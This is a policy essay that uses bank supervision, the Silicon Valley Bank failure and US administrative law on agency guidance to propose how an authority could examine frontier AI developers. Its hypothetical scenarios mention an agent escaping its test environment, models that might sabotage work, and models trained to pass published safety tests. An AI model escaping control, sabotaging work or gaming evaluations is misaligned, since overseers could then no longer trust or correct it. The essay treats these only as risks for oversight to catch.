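> **HYPOTHETICAL: Independent checks before a model's first internal use.** *Purpose.* Before a developer relies on a new model, someone who did not build it should try seriously to find mistakes in its safety evaluations. *Scope.* This page is for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It applies before staff first use such a model for any work other than testing it, and before they give it substantially greater access to company systems. It covers evaluations of sabotage, escape from the developer's control, and help with weapons or cyberattacks. *Expected practice.* At least one qualified person who neither trained the model nor designed the evaluations checks those evaluations. The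 checker can see all results, including those from abandoned runs, and can run further tests. The checker can take an objection directly to an executive who can delay the model's use and does not manage the team that built it. Checkers may use AI tools, but may not rely on the model they are checking. *Evidence accepted.* The authority will accept a short account by the checker of what they examined, what remained doubtful and what the developer changed. Existing records are enough, and the authority does not want a separate log. *Permitted alternatives.* The developer may use an outside evaluator, or another method that is at least as likely to find a serious mistake. If the check is unfinished, the developer may begin limited use with safeguards that address the open questions. It should tell the authority within seven days what those safeguards are and when the check will end. *Force.*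 This page is not a rule. The authority will not criticize a developer merely for departing from it, but may ask how the developer achieves the same purpose. *Expiry.* This page expires after 12 months unless the authority reviews the results and reissues it. *Objections.* A developer may object to this page, or to an examiner's use of it, by writing to a named official outside the examination team. The official will reply with reasons within 14 days. The developer need not change the disputed practice in the meantime.

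Suppose the developer with the inconclusive sabotage tests follows this page. The checker finds that the engineers ran one test six times and reported only the two runs in which the model behaved well. The checker objects, and the executive orders new tests. Meanwhile, the developer lets the model fix bugs in minor internal tools but keeps it away from the code for training its successor. An examiner who reads the account later can see both the objection and its effect. If checkers at the company had raised forty objections in a year and changed nothing, the examiner would have good reason to doubt their influence.

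The page takes its main test from the 2011 bank guidance but adds a question about what changed, so that a record of objections will not be enough. It expires after a year because the bank guidance lasted fifteen. A year may still be too long for AI, but a shorter period would give the authority little time to learn whether the checks were finding anything.

The route for objections is meant to address another weakness in bank supervision. According to Tahyar, regulators published 17 final decisions on banks' supervisory appeals in 2024, and banks won only one, in part. Regulators may have been right in the other cases, but a bank that saw those odds might not bother to appeal. If somebody outside the team answered objections quickly, a developer could dispute a request before it became a formal finding.

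The page does not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could receive a highly critical report from its checker and use the model anyway. The examiner would then need other grounds for requesting the two-month delay. An internal checker depends on the developer for a salary and perhaps for valuable shares, so an examiner might reasonably suggest an outsider for the most dangerous uses. The authority might have to invite public comment before issuing the page, depending on how much force the page had in practice.

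### How a vague or rigid version would fail

A vague version might read, "Developers should ensure appropriate independent review of safety evaluations, commensurate with risk." Few people would object to this, but it would not tell a developer what to do. One company might ask the evaluation team's own manager to sign a form, while a more cautious one might hire consultants and record every meeting. Examiners might also disagree about whether the manager's signature is enough or an outside evaluator is needed, and developers would learn the real expectation through private conversations.

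Banks had this trouble with the word "model" in the 2011 guidance. They could not get clear answers on whether adding a large language model to a system meant they were using a "model", according to RiskTemplate (2026), a seller of compliance documents. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, complained that the guidance had created "a great deal of regulatory uncertainty" and made it harder for banks to innovate.

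An over-prescriptive version might read: "Three employees outside the model team shall run the twelve tests listed below on the final model, complete the 60-question form at least ten days before deployment, and repeat the process annually." A developer would know what this meant, and an examiner could easily check it. But the company could train its models to pass the twelve tests, while nobody looked for a new kind of sabotage that the list left out. Staff might use earlier versions of the model for months before one was called final and tested. A small developer might not have three suitable people to spare, and would not be allowed to use an outside evaluator instead.

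The annual repeat, like an annual examination, would be too slow for models that developers soon replace. RiskTemplate describes a similar problem in banks, where validation teams reviewed models on a fixed annual schedule although the models updated in real time.

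## Turning a concern into a finding and seeing it corrected

When a firm falls short of an authority's written expectations, examiners have to decide whether the weakness deserves a formal finding, such as an MRA, and what to do if the firm is slow to correct it. At Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, examiners issued dozens of findings but did not get the most dangerous problems fixed. The case is unusually well documented because the Federal Reserve later published summaries of findings that would normally have stayed confidential.

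### How Silicon Valley Bank failed

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the venture capital funds that invest in them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco supervised it together with a California state agency. *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, reports that the bank's assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021. Most of the new money came from start-ups depositing what investors had given them.

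Federal insurance covers $250,000 per depositor, and many of these companies kept far more than that in their accounts. At the end of 2022 about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, so its customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds backed by the government or its agencies. Such bonds rarely default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bank's main bond portfolio had a duration of 6.2 years, so a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would cut its value by roughly 6%. Accounting rules let the bank leave these losses out of its reported profits as long as it intended to hold the bonds until they matured.

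At first, examiners rated the bank highly and gave it little attention. Only three or four were permanently assigned to it. Under a model the Federal Reserve used to plan examinations, the recommended time for reviewing liquidity, the bank's ability to pay its depositors on demand, was just 50 hours a year. When the pandemic began, officials judged the bank to be low-risk and canceled five examinations. The hours examiners spent on the bank fell from 7,919 in 2019 to 6,872 in 2020, although it was growing quickly. In three consecutive annual examinations, they gave its liquidity a 1, the best grade.

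In mid-2021 the bank became large enough to move to the Federal Reserve's program for big banks, and a new team began to find problems almost immediately:

- 2 November 2021: Examiners issued six findings on liquidity. They told the bank that its stress test, which estimated how much cash it would need in a crisis, made unsuitable assumptions about depositors. Its plan for emergency borrowing was also unrealistic.
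- April 2022: The bank had exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk, as it had on and off since 2017. It responded by assuming that depositors would stay longer. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* calls this assumption "counterintuitive". It made the measured risk smaller, but the bank still owned the same bonds.
- 31 May 2022: Examiners issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit.
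- July 2022: The bank removed the last of the contracts that protected its income against rising rates. A new stress test showed that it would run short of cash in a crisis, and by the end of August the 30-day shortfall was about $18 billion.
- 17 August 2022: Examiners lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3. They lowered the liquidity grade only from 1 to 2, which still meant "satisfactory".
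- October 2022: The bank changed two more assumptions, which cut the cash its stress test required by about $13 billion.
- 15 November 2022: Examiners issued an MRA on interest rate risk, because the bank's model had predicted that its income would rise when it was falling. They also planned to lower the related grade, but the bank failed before they sent the letter.

By the end of 2022 the bonds had lost about $17.7 billion in value, which was more than the bank's $15.5 billion of capital. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise $2 billion from investors. Customers began to speculate on social media about whether it was solvent. On 9 March they withdrew $42 billion, and the next day they asked for another $100 billion, which brought the total to about 86% of the bank's deposits. The bank could not pay, and California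 closed it on 10 March. The FDIC later estimated the cost to the deposit insurance fund at $16.1 billion.

The bank still had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*. The oldest dated from June 2019, and all six liquidity findings had been open for 16 months.

### What examiners missed and what they did not press

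Examiners never appreciated how quickly depositors might leave. The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that examiners, like the bank's managers, seemed to assume that customers were loyal. The examiners were also reassured by the bank's large bond holdings, which it could in principle sell, but they did not work out how much it would lose by selling them. In January 2023, staff preparing the next ratings still had no plan to lower the liquidity grade. According to notes from that month, described in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, the grade could go up or down depending on what depositors did.

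In June 2022 the Federal Reserve's surveillance staff warned that banks with large unrealized losses might have to sell bonds at a loss if depositors withdrew their money, and named Silicon Valley Bank as one of the most exposed. The examiners assigned to the bank had access to the warning but did not change their plans.

They also saw several serious problems and did not press them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, which uses the initials of the bank's holding company, gives these examples:

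- The breaches of the interest rate limit were evident in the examinations of 2020, 2021 and 2022, but examiners issued no finding about them.
- The bank told examiners in January 2022 that it was considering the new assumption about deposits. They recorded no concern.
- The bank called its 30-day cash shortfall "operational", and examiners accepted the label. The shortfall apparently violated a binding rule.
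- The team considered a full examination of interest rate risk in 2022 but put it off until the third quarter of 2023.

In February 2021, supervisors told the bank to expect an enforcement agreement over its weak information technology. According to the Federal Reserve, they later dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. They planned another agreement in August 2022 but had not finished it seven months later.

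The bank's high profits made its weaknesses look less urgent. The new team was also reluctant to downgrade a bank that colleagues had rated satisfactory a few months earlier. It therefore postponed the 2021 ratings to collect more evidence and did not issue them until August 2022. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describes the approach as "too deliberative".

The official reviews disagree about how much the Federal Reserve's leaders were to blame. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required this. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general was more critical of the examiners and did not blame a less assertive culture.

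Both reviews were also written with hindsight, which makes warnings look more obvious. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, requested the first one three days after the bank failed (Federal Reserve, *Preface*, 2023), and the Federal Reserve published it about six weeks later. The reviews also cannot show how many banks had similar findings and survived, or how many failures examiners prevented. The Federal Reserve concedes that stricter standards might not have saved the bank. Even without hindsight, though, 16 months was a long time to leave a bank without a credible plan for borrowing in an emergency.

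### The August 2026 rule

The OCC and the FDIC concluded from the 2023 bank failures that examiners should focus on serious financial risks. On 27 August 2026 they issued a joint rule, in effect since 2 November, that limits when they can call a practice unsafe or unsound and when they can issue a matter requiring attention (MRA).

Both tests first require that the bank's conduct be "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation", so taking a large but prudent risk does not meet either test. In the Federal Register, the agencies declined to list these standards and left them to examiners' judgment, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning". They agreed, however, that a bank need not match the best practices examiners find at its competitors.

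The tests differ in how probable the harm must be. Conduct is unsafe or unsound only if continuing it "is likely to" materially harm the bank's financial condition or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. For an MRA, it is enough that the conduct "could reasonably be expected to" do so "under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions". Conduct that has already done material harm to the bank meets both tests.

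Suppose that in early 2022 a bank has imprudently used uninsured deposits to buy many long-term bonds. Its examiners think that interest rates could rise sharply, but they cannot show that this is likely. They can still issue an MRA, because a sharp rise is foreseeable even if it is not the most probable outcome. To order the bank to stop, they would have to show that harm was likely. The agencies use almost the same example, and believe the MRA test would have allowed examiners to act on the risks at Silicon Valley Bank.

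The agencies did not set a numerical threshold for "likely", although commenters had suggested figures such as 10% or 51%. They said only that harm must be more than speculative or merely possible. That test is still stricter than the standard John Horne described to Congress in 1966, which referred to the "possible consequences" of imprudent conduct.

Harm here means financial losses or damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to its reputation counts only if it affects one of these. Small losses do not count, even if they are certain.

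Examiners don't have to predict any harm if the bank has actually violated a banking law. They may issue an MRA for the violation itself, but the agencies intend to do this only when it:

- is part of a pattern or is widespread in the bank;
- has more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, its records or its customers;
- requires more than minimal compensation;
- involves misconduct by insiders.

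Any one of these is enough. For a lesser violation, the agency can tell the bank to correct it but generally cannot ask for more. A violation that examiners only expect to happen does not qualify, nor does a failure to follow the agencies' own guidelines.

If a weakness meets none of these tests, examiners can still mention it as a "supervisory observation". They cannot require a plan, monitor whether the bank follows the advice, or suggest that they expect it to. They also cannot turn an observation into an MRA just because the bank has ignored it for years. But they can consider the underlying facts when they rate the bank, so a cautious manager may still want to act.

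The agencies must also tailor these tests to each bank. At a large, complex bank, a smaller harm counts as material, and examiners may look at a single line of business. Bad loans in one division of such a bank might justify an MRA, whereas examiners would normally consider all of a community bank's loans together.

The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin to banks, acknowledges that the rule narrows the range of practices that can lead to an MRA. The OCC expects this to save banks more than $100 million a year. It also acknowledges that the narrower test could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, lead to a bank failure, though it considers this unlikely.

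### Changes at the Federal Reserve

The rule does not apply to the Federal Reserve, which was Silicon Valley Bank's federal supervisor but has moved in the same direction, mainly through guidance. In a statement of supervisory operating principles published in November 2025, it told its examiners to put material financial risks first and not to let paperwork distract them. It also told them to reserve formal findings for serious weaknesses and use non-binding observations for the rest. In 2026 it joined the other agencies in softening their guidance on models.

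Instructions to staff can be issued quickly, but a future vice chair could withdraw them just as quickly. The OCC and the FDIC would normally need a new rule to undo their own changes.

The Federal Reserve also revised its rating system for large bank holding companies in November 2025, this time after inviting comments. The system gives a company one of four grades in each of three areas: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A company used to need one of the top two grades in every area to count as "well managed". It can now receive the third grade, "Deficient-1", in one area and keep that status.

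In August 2022, examiners gave Silicon Valley Bank's parent company acceptable grades for capital and liquidity and a Deficient-1 for governance and controls. Under the revised system, the parent would not have lost its "well managed" status because of these grades alone. It would still have lost the status because the bank it owned had an overall rating of 3. But a similar company whose bank had a 2 would now avoid restrictions on its expansion.

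### Paperwork or early warning

The agencies' main argument is that examiners spent too much time on paperwork, and the list of open findings at Silicon Valley Bank partly supports this. Of the 31 findings, 14 concerned information technology, data or technology suppliers, and only one interest rate risk. Kupiec (2023) testified to the Senate that virtually all the corrective recommendations dealt with processes, and that none addressed the actual danger from the bank's funding and its bonds.

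Such findings also take up a bank's money and its directors' attention. A bank may hire consultants at up to $1,200 an hour to respond to an MRA, and its directors have to read the reports. A board with 31 problems to fix may not realize which one could destroy the bank.

Critics of the rule replied that weak processes can be an early sign of losses, and that examiners who have to wait until harm is likely may be too late to prevent it. Some also feared that banks would neglect their controls to increase profits, and that examiners would be unable to act on unlikely but very serious risks.

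The 2023 failure supports the critics too. In November 2021 examiners criticized the bank for not properly testing its sources of emergency cash, which looks like a typical process finding. When the run came, the bank had pledged few assets to the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility, had never tested a transaction there and could not move its bonds quickly enough. The Federal Reserve thinks this may have hastened the bank's failure, though the loans might not have saved it. Weak internal checks had also made it easier for managers to change inconvenient assumptions.

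The agencies answered that their critics had not demonstrated the link they asserted between weak procedures and financial losses. That is a reasonable objection to treating every missing document as a danger. But the untested borrowing plan, from a failure the agencies themselves cite, is a fairly clear example of the link.

The two teams of examiners at Silicon Valley Bank made nearly opposite mistakes. The first noticed that controls were weak but excused them because the bank was making money. The second concentrated on the controls and paid too little attention to the falling value of the bonds. A rule that directs examiners to focus on financial harm should help with the second mistake, but it could make the first more common.

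Examiners could have avoided both by explaining what the bad stress test meant. If the bank could not estimate how much cash it would need in a crisis, nobody had good reason to call its cash sufficient. Examiners could have used the finding to tell the bank to hold more cash until the test was reliable. Instead, they asked for a better test, and the bank was free to run the same risk while it worked on one.

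### Three invented AI findings

An AI authority might adopt a similar threshold, with catastrophic harm in place of financial harm. Suppose its examiners find three problems at an invented developer:

- Late evaluations: Staff used a new model for nine days before the company finished testing it for sabotage. The results were reassuring.
- An unstaffed safety role: The company monitors its AI agents for dangerous behavior, but the person who reviewed the alerts left five months ago and nobody has taken over.
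- An unreported incident: An agent escaped from its test environment. It did no damage, and the company did not tell the authority.

None of these would count as an unsafe practice, because none is likely to cause a catastrophe. An MRA would be easier to justify, but the examiners would still have trouble showing that catastrophic harm "could reasonably be expected".

In the case of the unstaffed role, an examiner might think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that a missed alert will lead to $100 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $100 million a year ($100 billion × 0.001), enough to pay for many reviewers. But few people would say they reasonably expect something with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Another examiner might put the chance at 1 in 100,000, which would reduce the expected loss to $1 million a year. No record of past AI catastrophes exists to settle the disagreement, so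 the developer could call both estimates speculative.

The finding would therefore probably become an observation, which the developer could ignore. It would remain a finding if a law required the developer to fill the post. For example, federal rules required Silicon Valley Bank's parent to have a chief risk officer, and examiners could have cited a violation when it went without one for most of 2022. They decided not to because the company was looking for a replacement.

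The late evaluations would probably become an observation too, especially since the results were good. But if the developer had promised in its published framework to finish the tests before using the model, examiners in New York could cite the broken promise without estimating the danger.

The concern about the unreported incident is the most likely to survive as a finding, provided that a law required the report. New York's law might not have required it, because nobody was hurt. Even under a broader law, a single missed report might count only as a minor violation, and the authority could then do little more than tell the developer to file the report.

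The bank threshold therefore works best for breaches of clear legal duties. It is much less useful for problems that no law mentions and that could contribute to a rare disaster, and these problems are among the main reasons to have examiners.

An AI authority could instead ask whether the developer's claim that its model is safe enough relies on a safeguard that is missing or broken. If the company says that the risk is low because people review its agents' alerts, and nobody has reviewed them for five months, it has lost part of the basis for its claim. An examiner can establish this without estimating the probability of a disaster. The late tests and the escape would also qualify if the company's safety argument depended on testing before use and on secure test environments. An untidy meeting record would not qualify, which should address some of the complaints about paperwork.

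A developer could avoid findings under this test by claiming to rely on fewer safeguards. The authority would then have to go back to judging how much risk is acceptable.

### An escalation ladder with deadlines

Besides a clear threshold for findings, examiners need to know what happens after they issue a finding, and when. A better threshold would not have helped with the findings that Silicon Valley Bank left open for 16 months. The hypothetical escalation steps below have short deadlines because a developer can replace a model within months.

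| Step | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The examiner asks for the facts in writing, and the developer replies | 5 days after the question |
| Decision | The examiner closes the matter, makes a non-binding observation or issues a finding that names the failed safeguard | 10 days after the reply |
| Interim safeguard | If the model is in use, the developer limits the danger while it works on the problem | 3 days after the finding |
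| Correction | The developer fixes the problem or shows that another method works equally well | 30 days after the finding, unless it sets another date |
| Senior decision | An official outside the examination team escalates, allows one extension or closes the finding, and records the reasons | 7 days after a missed deadline |
| Board commitment | The developer's board signs a specific promise with a date | 14 days after the senior decision |
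| Formal action | The authority opens a case or refers the matter to a body that can | 14 days after the board refuses or breaks its promise |

Suppose the developer with the inconclusive sabotage tests lets its new model work on the code for training the model's successor. An examiner asks about this on day 0 and issues a finding by day 15. The developer must stop the model from working on that code by day 18 and produce better tests by day 45. If it does nothing and its board refuses to make a promise, the authority reaches the last step by day 80. An official who sees an immediate danger could skip the intermediate steps.

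The interim safeguard is much of what makes the two-month delay acceptable. The developer can continue to use the model for less sensitive tasks, and it can shorten the restriction by finishing the tests sooner. If it disputes the finding, it should keep the safeguard in place during the appeal but could wait to make the full correction. This is stricter than the hypothetical expectation on independent checks, which lets a developer continue a disputed practice, because by this stage an examiner has found a specific safeguard that does not work.

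The senior official has to give reasons for not escalating as well as for escalating. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could delay a downgrade or drop an enforcement agreement more easily than justify one, and an individual examiner may have little to gain from a fight with a powerful firm. If the reasons were recorded, somebody would at least have to defend a decision not to act.

Examiners should also close findings promptly. The OCC and the FDIC acknowledged that they had often kept MRAs open long after banks had fixed the problem, because examiners wanted proof that the improvement would last. This makes it harder for directors to see which problems remain. An examiner of AI developers could close a finding within ten days of seeing that the safeguard works, and check it again at the next horizontal review.

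Few AI authorities could take every step in this escalation today. The European Commission might be able to take the last one, and New York's DIGIT could refer some cases to the attorney general, but the American and British testing institutes could go no further than asking a developer's board for a commitment.

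## Keeping guidance within administrative law

A developer that objects to a published expectation, or to a finding based on one, may go to court to challenge the authority's right to issue it. In the United States, the usual complaint is that officials wrote a rule but called it guidance, and so avoided asking the public for comments. Banks have made this complaint for years with little success in court, but the banking agencies have conceded much of what the banks wanted.

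### When an agency has to ask for comments

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets out how a federal agency makes a rule. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register and lets anyone comment in writing. It then considers the comments and publishes the final rule with an explanation, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Courts sometimes strike down a rule because the agency ignored a serious objection, so agencies answer comments at length, and the process can easily take a year.

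The act exempts two kinds of document that matter for supervision. An agency uses an interpretive rule to explain what it thinks the law already requires, and a general statement of policy to tell the public how it plans to use its discretion.

Suppose a statute requires AI developers to test a model "before use". If an authority announces that "use" includes use by the developer's own staff, it has issued an interpretive rule. If it announces that examiners will look first at developers whose safety tests nobody has checked, it has issued a statement of policy. It can issue either without inviting public comment. But if it announces that every developer must hire three outside checkers, it has created a new duty and must follow the full rulemaking procedure.

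An agency can also skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency. Courts are often reluctant to accept this justification and may expect the agency to take comments afterward.

These exemptions help firms as well as agencies. Parrillo told Congress that guidance is a very important way of making federal agencies more transparent (*Written Testimony of Nicholas R. Parrillo*, 2018). Without it, a firm would have to work out an agency's views from what individual officials said and did.

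### How courts recognize a rule

Agencies often end a guidance document by saying that it isn't binding, but judges don't always accept this. The clearest example is *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many of the challenges to federal agencies.

Under a 1992 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule, states issuing permits to power plants and factories had to add periodic testing if an emission standard required none. In 1998 two EPA officials signed 19 pages of guidance that also required states to judge whether the testing in existing standards was good enough, and to require more if it was not. A state could therefore tell a company to test a smokestack every month instead of once a year, and the companies claimed that one such test could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

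Power companies and industry groups sued. EPA replied that the guidance was not binding, and cited a disclaimer in the last paragraph. The judges dismissed the disclaimer as boilerplate that EPA had been adding to its guidance since 1991. They wrote of the rest of the document, "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates." In their view, guidance is binding in practice if an agency:

- acts as if it controls what officials in the field do;
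- treats it in the same way as a rule made with public comment;
- bases enforcement actions on it;
- leads companies or state officials to believe that permits will be invalid unless they follow it.

EPA had admitted that its position on the central question was settled, and state officials were already insisting on extra monitoring when they negotiated permits. The court concluded that EPA had in effect amended its 1992 rule without asking for comments. The Clean Air Act, not the APA, set the comment procedure that EPA skipped, but courts ask much the same questions under both.

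Two years later, in *General Electric Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2002), the D.C. Circuit considered EPA guidance on calculating the health risks of PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The court asked whether the document looked binding on its face, or whether EPA applied it in a way that showed it was binding. EPA had let companies choose between two methods. But according to a summary, Environmental Law Reporter's *General Elec. Co. v. EPA*, they had to use one or the other, so the court struck the document down. The court rejected EPA's argument that it might revise the guidance later, because an agency can revise any rule.

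Agencies also win such cases. The D.C. Circuit (2017) declined to review some EPA provisions on particle pollution because they bound neither the agency nor anyone else. The D.C. Circuit (2019), quoting one of its earlier opinions, called this area of law "byzantine" and dismissed a challenge to an EPA memorandum because the memorandum had no direct legal consequences. Other courts emphasize different factors. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, asks whether officials remain genuinely free to use their discretion.

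Under all these tests, the wording of a document matters, but so does what officials do after they publish it. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit said that an agency applying a policy statement must be ready to defend the policy as if it had never issued the statement. An AI examiner who wanted a developer to have its safety tests checked would therefore have to explain why the lack of a check was dangerous at that company, rather than just cite the guidance.

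### Why banks rarely sue

Few banks have asked a court to apply these tests to their examiners. Courts normally review an agency's action only if it is final, meaning the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences. According to *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* (Tarullo 2022), a matter requiring attention (MRA) does not appear to meet this standard, because it does not by itself change a bank's legal rights.

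A supervisory rating comes closer to being reviewable in court. In *Builders Bank v. FDIC* (2017), a federal appeals court in Chicago left open the possibility that courts could review some parts of a rating. But Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, doubted that a rating was final until it had a concrete consequence, so a bank might have to wait until, for example, the FDIC raised its insurance premium.

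The dispute must also be ripe, meaning that the facts are settled enough for a court to decide it. In *Appalachian Power*, EPA wanted the court to wait for a challenge to a particular permit. The court refused, because whether EPA could order the reviews at all did not depend on any one permit. A bank that objected to a vaguer expectation, such as "appropriate" checks on its models, might have more trouble, since what is appropriate depends on the bank.

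Confidentiality makes it harder for a bank to prove that examiners treat guidance as binding. The best evidence would be a comparison with other banks' cases, but the bank cannot see the letters examiners send them. A public lawsuit would also draw attention to weaknesses the bank's depositors may not know about.

Even a bank that won in court might gain little. Its rating could remain in force during the case, and the agency could then support the same rating with new evidence. The examiners would also return the following year, whatever the outcome. Tarullo notes that banks may worry about damaging their relationship with examiners even when they consider an appeal inside the agency.

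A trade association can sue on behalf of its members, so no single bank has to confront its examiners. This would protect frontier AI developers less, because there are so few of them. But a large developer can easily afford lawyers, and it usually needs much less from an AI authority than a bank needs from its regulators. An authority should probably expect developers to be quicker to sue than banks are.

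### Why firms follow guidance they could ignore

Nicholas Parrillo, a Yale law professor, studied whether guidance really is voluntary. For his article "Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind", he interviewed 135 people, including officials, industry lawyers, executives and members of advocacy groups, in eight areas of regulation. In a summary for Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, he wrote that complaints that guidance was binding in practice were often well founded.

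He did not mainly blame officials who set out to evade the law. Firms have reasons to comply that would exist even if every official were scrupulous:

- A firm that needs an agency's approval for a product may find it cheaper to follow the guidance than to argue and wait.
- A firm that the agency inspects repeatedly wants a good relationship with it.
- A firm may fear an investigation even if it would probably win the case.
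- A firm's own compliance staff often want to follow published good practice, and they can use the guidance to persuade their colleagues.

Officials have reasons to be inflexible. Considering an exception takes time, and other firms may ask for the same treatment. An official who grants some requests and refuses others can also look biased. Parrillo's study became the basis for advice from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in agency procedure. The Conference said agencies should give people a fair opportunity to argue for a different lawful approach.

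Interviews can explain why firms comply with guidance but not how often they do. They still suggest that compliance is poor evidence that the guidance is an unlawful rule, because a firm may comply for its own reasons. A court learns more from what happened when a firm refused to comply.

The influence of a firm's own staff may matter most of the four reasons in AI. American developers do not generally need a government license to release a model, and most are not yet subject to regular inspections. But a developer's safety researchers may already want an independent check on their tests. An official page that recommended one would help them argue for it, even if the authority could not enforce the recommendation.

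### The leveraged lending guidance

The best-known dispute over bank guidance concerned leveraged loans, which banks make to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to pay for a takeover. In March 2013 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC issued joint guidance on these loans. Most of it described risks in general terms, but the agencies also wrote that debt of more than six times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization "raises concerns for most industries".

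A company that earned $100 million by this measure and owed $650 million would exceed the threshold, but the guidance did not forbid banks to lend to it. Tarullo, who was at the Federal Reserve at the time, writes that many banks continued to make such loans, and that examiners used the number to start a conversation in which bankers could explain why a particular loan was safe. Banks could reply that such a specific number left examiners little choice but to question every loan above it. Bankers noticed the guidance, but how much it changed lending is a separate question.

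Tarullo finds the banks' complaint somewhat ironic, since they often ask regulators for exact figures. He suspects that they like a bright line when staying on one side of it guarantees safety, but not when crossing it brings more scrutiny.

#### A rule for Congress but not for the courts

No court decided whether the guidance was really a rule. Senator Pat Toomey of Pennsylvania asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress, whether the guidance was a rule under a different statute, the Congressional Review Act. In October 2017 the GAO said it was.

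The Congressional Review Act of 1996 requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and the GAO before they take effect. Congress can then cancel a rule by passing a resolution, which needs the president's signature unless Congress overrides a veto. The Senate can pass the resolution by a simple majority because it cannot be filibustered. Afterward, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law permits it.

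The agencies had argued that their guidance was only a general statement of policy. That argument would be good under the APA, which exempts such statements from public comment, but it failed under the Congressional Review Act, which has no such exemption. The same document can therefore be both a policy statement that needs no public comment and a rule that Congress may cancel. The agencies had asked for comments on a draft in 2012, but they still had to send the final text to Congress.

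The GAO's decision did not cancel the guidance, and Congress never voted to do so. But in May 2018 Congress used a resolution to cancel a 2013 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau bulletin on car loans, which the GAO had also found to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. This was the first time Congress had used the act to cancel guidance.

The leveraged lending guidance lost its force more gradually. In February 2018 Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, said that banks could lend outside it as long as they did so safely. The OCC and the FDIC withdrew it in December 2025, in an announcement that the Federal Reserve did not join. The agencies changed their policy without a court ordering them to.

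### Promises about guidance in 2018 and 2021

In September 2018, after the GAO's decision, the three bank agencies and two other financial regulators issued a joint statement to reassure banks about guidance in general. They said that guidance does not have the force of law and that they do not take enforcement actions based on it. They also said that examiners would not criticize a bank for "violating" guidance, and that the agencies would try to use fewer numerical thresholds like the one for leveraged loans.

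The statement's weakness was that it was itself only guidance. That November, two bank trade associations petitioned the agencies to turn it into a rule and to stop issuing MRAs unless a bank had broken the law or engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice.

After taking comments, the agencies adopted the rules in early 2021, binding themselves to the main promises. They specified that examiners could not use an MRA to criticize a bank for departing from guidance. But they refused to limit MRAs to violations of law and unsafe practices, because they wanted examiners to be able to raise problems early. Examiners could still mention guidance as an example of good practice.

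Tarullo points out an ambiguity in this position. The agencies said that guidance outlines their "supervisory expectations", but it is unclear what an expectation means if they would not enforce it. He answers that guidance directs examiners' attention. An examiner who reads that banks should check their suppliers' models will look for such checks, and may find a real weakness. The MRA should then describe that weakness and the harm it could cause.

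The August 2026 rule on unsafe practices and MRAs gave the banks more of what they had asked for in 2018, again by the agencies' choice. OCC and FDIC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* explains the new definition as a matter of policy and supervisory experience within the agencies' statutory authority, and does not attribute it to a court order. It even quotes a 1978 decision in which the Fifth Circuit said that Congress had meant to leave "the progressive definition and eradication of such practices" to the agencies' expertise.

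### The suit over stress tests

The banking industry's strongest legal challenge was to the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Each year the Fed devises a hypothetical severe recession and uses its own models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. Since 2020 the result has helped set the bank's legal capital requirement. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% to 8% of its risk-weighted assets in the modeled recession, the bank must hold roughly four percentage points more than the basic minimum, plus an allowance for dividends.

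This requirement was clearly binding. The dispute was over whether the Federal Reserve also had to publish the models and recession scenarios for comment, since together they determine how much capital a bank needs. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that large banks were considering a lawsuit over this, but they did not file one then. Tarullo suggests that they may have expected President Trump's appointees to accommodate them.

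On 23 December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would ask for comments on major changes to its stress tests. Tarullo quotes its explanation: "The framework of administrative law has changed significantly in recent years." The next day the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and other business groups sued the Federal Reserve in a federal court in Ohio. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published its models and scenarios for comment.

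The banks therefore got most of what they wanted before any judge ruled on their argument. The Federal Reserve evidently thought it might lose, and other agencies can infer something about the risk from that, but its decision is not binding precedent for them.

The dispute matters for AI because publishing safety tests carries a similar risk. Supporters of secrecy feared that banks would arrange their investments to suit a published model rather than to survive a recession. A developer could likewise train its AI model to pass published safety tests. If an AI model had to pass an authority's tests before anyone could use it, developers might demand the right to see and comment on the tests. The authority would have a better argument for secrecy if it used the tests only to decide what to ask about next.

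### Whether the law supports supervisors' discretion

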